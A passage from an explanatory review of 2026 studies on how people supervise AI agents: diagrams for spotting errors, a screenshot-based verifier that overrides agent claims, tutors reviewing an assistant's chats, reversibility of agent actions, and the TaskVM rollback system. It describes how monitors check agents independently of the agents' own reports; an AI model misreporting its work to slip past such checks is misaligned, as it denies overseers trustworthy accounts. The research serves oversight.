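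A different kind of diagram, showing how data had moved between the agent's steps, worked better in *From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Twenty regular users of AI agents judged finished tasks involving files, Slack and Google Sheets. They reached the right verdict in 15 of 23 sessions with the diagram, compared with 7 of 23 with only the chat and the output.

The diagram helped most when the error changed the structure of the work. In one task, the instruction accidentally swapped the news articles meant for Slack with those meant for a spreadsheet. Five of six people noticed the swap with the diagram, and one of six noticed without it. The diagram made little difference when an agent accepted a fictional place in a CV as a European location. Three of six people noticed that mistake with the diagram, and two of six noticed without it. The agent's guess at the aquarium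 price is more like the CV mistake, which may explain why Microsoft's flowchart was less useful.

People who checked only the output were right in 1 of 10 sessions, while those who compared different sources, such as the instruction and the spreadsheet, were right in 17 of 23. But careful people may simply be more likely to compare sources. Every task contained an error, so the study can't show whether the diagram would make people reject good work.

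An AI model can do some of this comparing. Rosset and colleagues' verifier turns the user's instruction into a list of requirements before it sees what the agent did, then looks for the screenshots most relevant to each requirement. If a screenshot contradicts the agent's claim, the verifier relies on the screenshot. It agreed with human reviewers about as often as they agreed with each other, and wrongly passed 1–8% of failed runs, compared with at least 22% for two earlier verifiers.

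It is meant to test and train agents, but a product could use something similar to show a returning user which tasks to check first. It would still miss errors that the human reviewers overlooked, since it was measured against their verdicts.

### When review becomes a regular job

An office that delegates hundreds of tasks may have someone review them every week. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors with a similar job for three months. The tutors worked on a university statistics course where 159 students used an AI learning assistant, which was a chatbot rather than a GUI agent. Each tutor read anonymized conversations and gave feedback on at least five a week.

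After six weeks, the tutors described the work as repetitive. They also didn't know whether their feedback had any effect, or exactly how the assistant was supposed to behave. In week 9, the researchers made six changes:

- a filter for choosing which conversations to review
- a button for saving a conversation for later
- an inbox with comments on the tutor's own feedback
- a page for sharing conversations with other tutors
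- a way to send a message to the student
- a revision of the assistant's instructions, based on the tutors' feedback so far

The tutors liked the filter, which let them pick more interesting conversations, and the sharing page gave them a sense of community. Nearly all felt more competent at the work after the changes. However, all but one rated the work as only as sociable as before or less so, and many still doubted that their feedback mattered.

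The interface could not fix some problems. One tutor had criticized a behaviour in one conversation and its opposite in another. A better interface can reveal such contradictions, but somebody still has to decide what the assistant should do. Likewise, an office reviewing expense claims would need a rule for when an estimated amount is acceptable.

The study measured how the tutors experienced the work, not how many mistakes they caught, and the tutors used the new interface for only about three weeks. It is therefore better evidence of what makes regular review tedious than of what makes it accurate.

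### What can the user still undo?

Finding a mistake is useful only if the user can do something about it. *Task-State Governance* divides an agent's actions into three groups:

- **Reversible actions** leave nothing behind once undone, such as ticking a box in a form that nobody has submitted.
- **Compensatable actions** are reversible at a cost. An agent that announces the wrong meeting date can send a correction, but colleagues have already read the first message.
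- **Irreversible actions** can't be taken back, such as deleting an account's archive or completing a financial settlement.

The group depends on more than the type of action. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) gives three conditions for exact restoration: there must be a full record of the earlier state, the user must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A backup may meet the first condition, but the third still fails if a stranger has seen a private document.

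Background work also creates a problem because the user may keep working in the same file. Waghmare and Sufi tested this with text files that someone had edited after the agent. Restoring the old copy removed the agent's mistake but also erased the later work in all eight cases. A merging tool removed only the agent's edit when the later edit was in a different paragraph. When both edits affected the same line, the tool left the file unchanged for a person to resolve.

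The same action can also be easy to undo in one program and impossible in another. When the researchers reopened a closed browser tab, Chromium and Firefox recovered unsaved text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three recovered unsaved text from an editor with formatting. The test conditions differed between browsers, so the results don't rank them fairly, but they do show that reopening a tab is not a reliable way to recover a half-written message.

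If a shop or airline accepts cancellations only for a short time, an early review is worth more than a thorough one.

### Building undo into the agent

Few systems for long-running agents offer a way to undo what the agent did. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents that keep information between tasks, found a rollback mechanism in 27 of 435 works. Mechanisms for undoing effects outside the system, such as payments, were even rarer.

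Existing methods mostly return the agent to an earlier point. The GUI agent in *PrecogUI* (2026) can press Back, close a window or restart a test task, but it can't reverse an effect outside the test. *AgentRewind* (2026) restores the agent's working memory and its environment to a saved checkpoint but keeps information from the failed attempt so the agent can try something else. Four participants in Microsoft's first study wanted a way to return to the step with the error, change it and continue from there.

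The October 2026 proposal in *Task-State Governance*, called TaskVM, goes further by trying to repair changes across several applications. Suppose a user wants to postpone a project briefing by a day:

1. The user specifies what should change (the calendar entry and the team announcement) and what must stay the same (a flight booking). TaskVM displays these next to what the applications currently show.
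2. The agent makes the changes by clicking and typing. TaskVM records each completed action and whether it is reversible, compensatable or irreversible.
3. A separate call to the AI model examines new screenshots. It checks that the briefing has moved and the flight hasn't changed, without relying on the agent's report.
4. If the user asks for a rollback, TaskVM uses the recorded actions to work out what it can repair. A preview shows which effects will remain.
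5. The agent reverses what it can. It might restore the old calendar date and send the team a correction. TaskVM marks irreversible actions as locked.

The second half of the first step is unusual because an instruction to move a briefing normally doesn't mention the flight, so a reviewer might never think to check it. But the user still has to know in advance what needs protecting.

In a test with 36 tasks in simulated applications, TaskVM met every requirement in 21, compared with 18 for an ordinary agent using the same model and 17 for one that planned first. These differences are small. TaskVM stood out more at undoing changes, restoring the earlier state in four of six applicable tasks. The other agents had no command for this and failed in all eight of theirs.

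TaskVM also took 2.2 times as long as the ordinary agent, or about nine minutes per task instead of four. The delay matters less if the agent runs in the background.

The researchers then had 37 people use TaskVM and a chat interface to supervise recorded runs. On a seven-point scale, participants rated their control over recovery at 5.6 with TaskVM and 4.6 with chat, and their trust at 5.5 and 4.4. Eleven people used rollback with TaskVM, and two did with chat. But when the researchers scored participants' own corrections, 18 of 35 ended correctly with each interface. Microsoft's final study also found that people felt better about the new interface but did not perform measurably better with it.

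Rollback can fail. In a separate set of 18 harder tests, the only failure was a rollback that went wrong because the confirming click was mistimed while a signing window was open. TaskVM can check only what appears on the screen. If it cancels a flight, a new screenshot may show the booking as cancelled, but the user still has to check their bank account for the refund.
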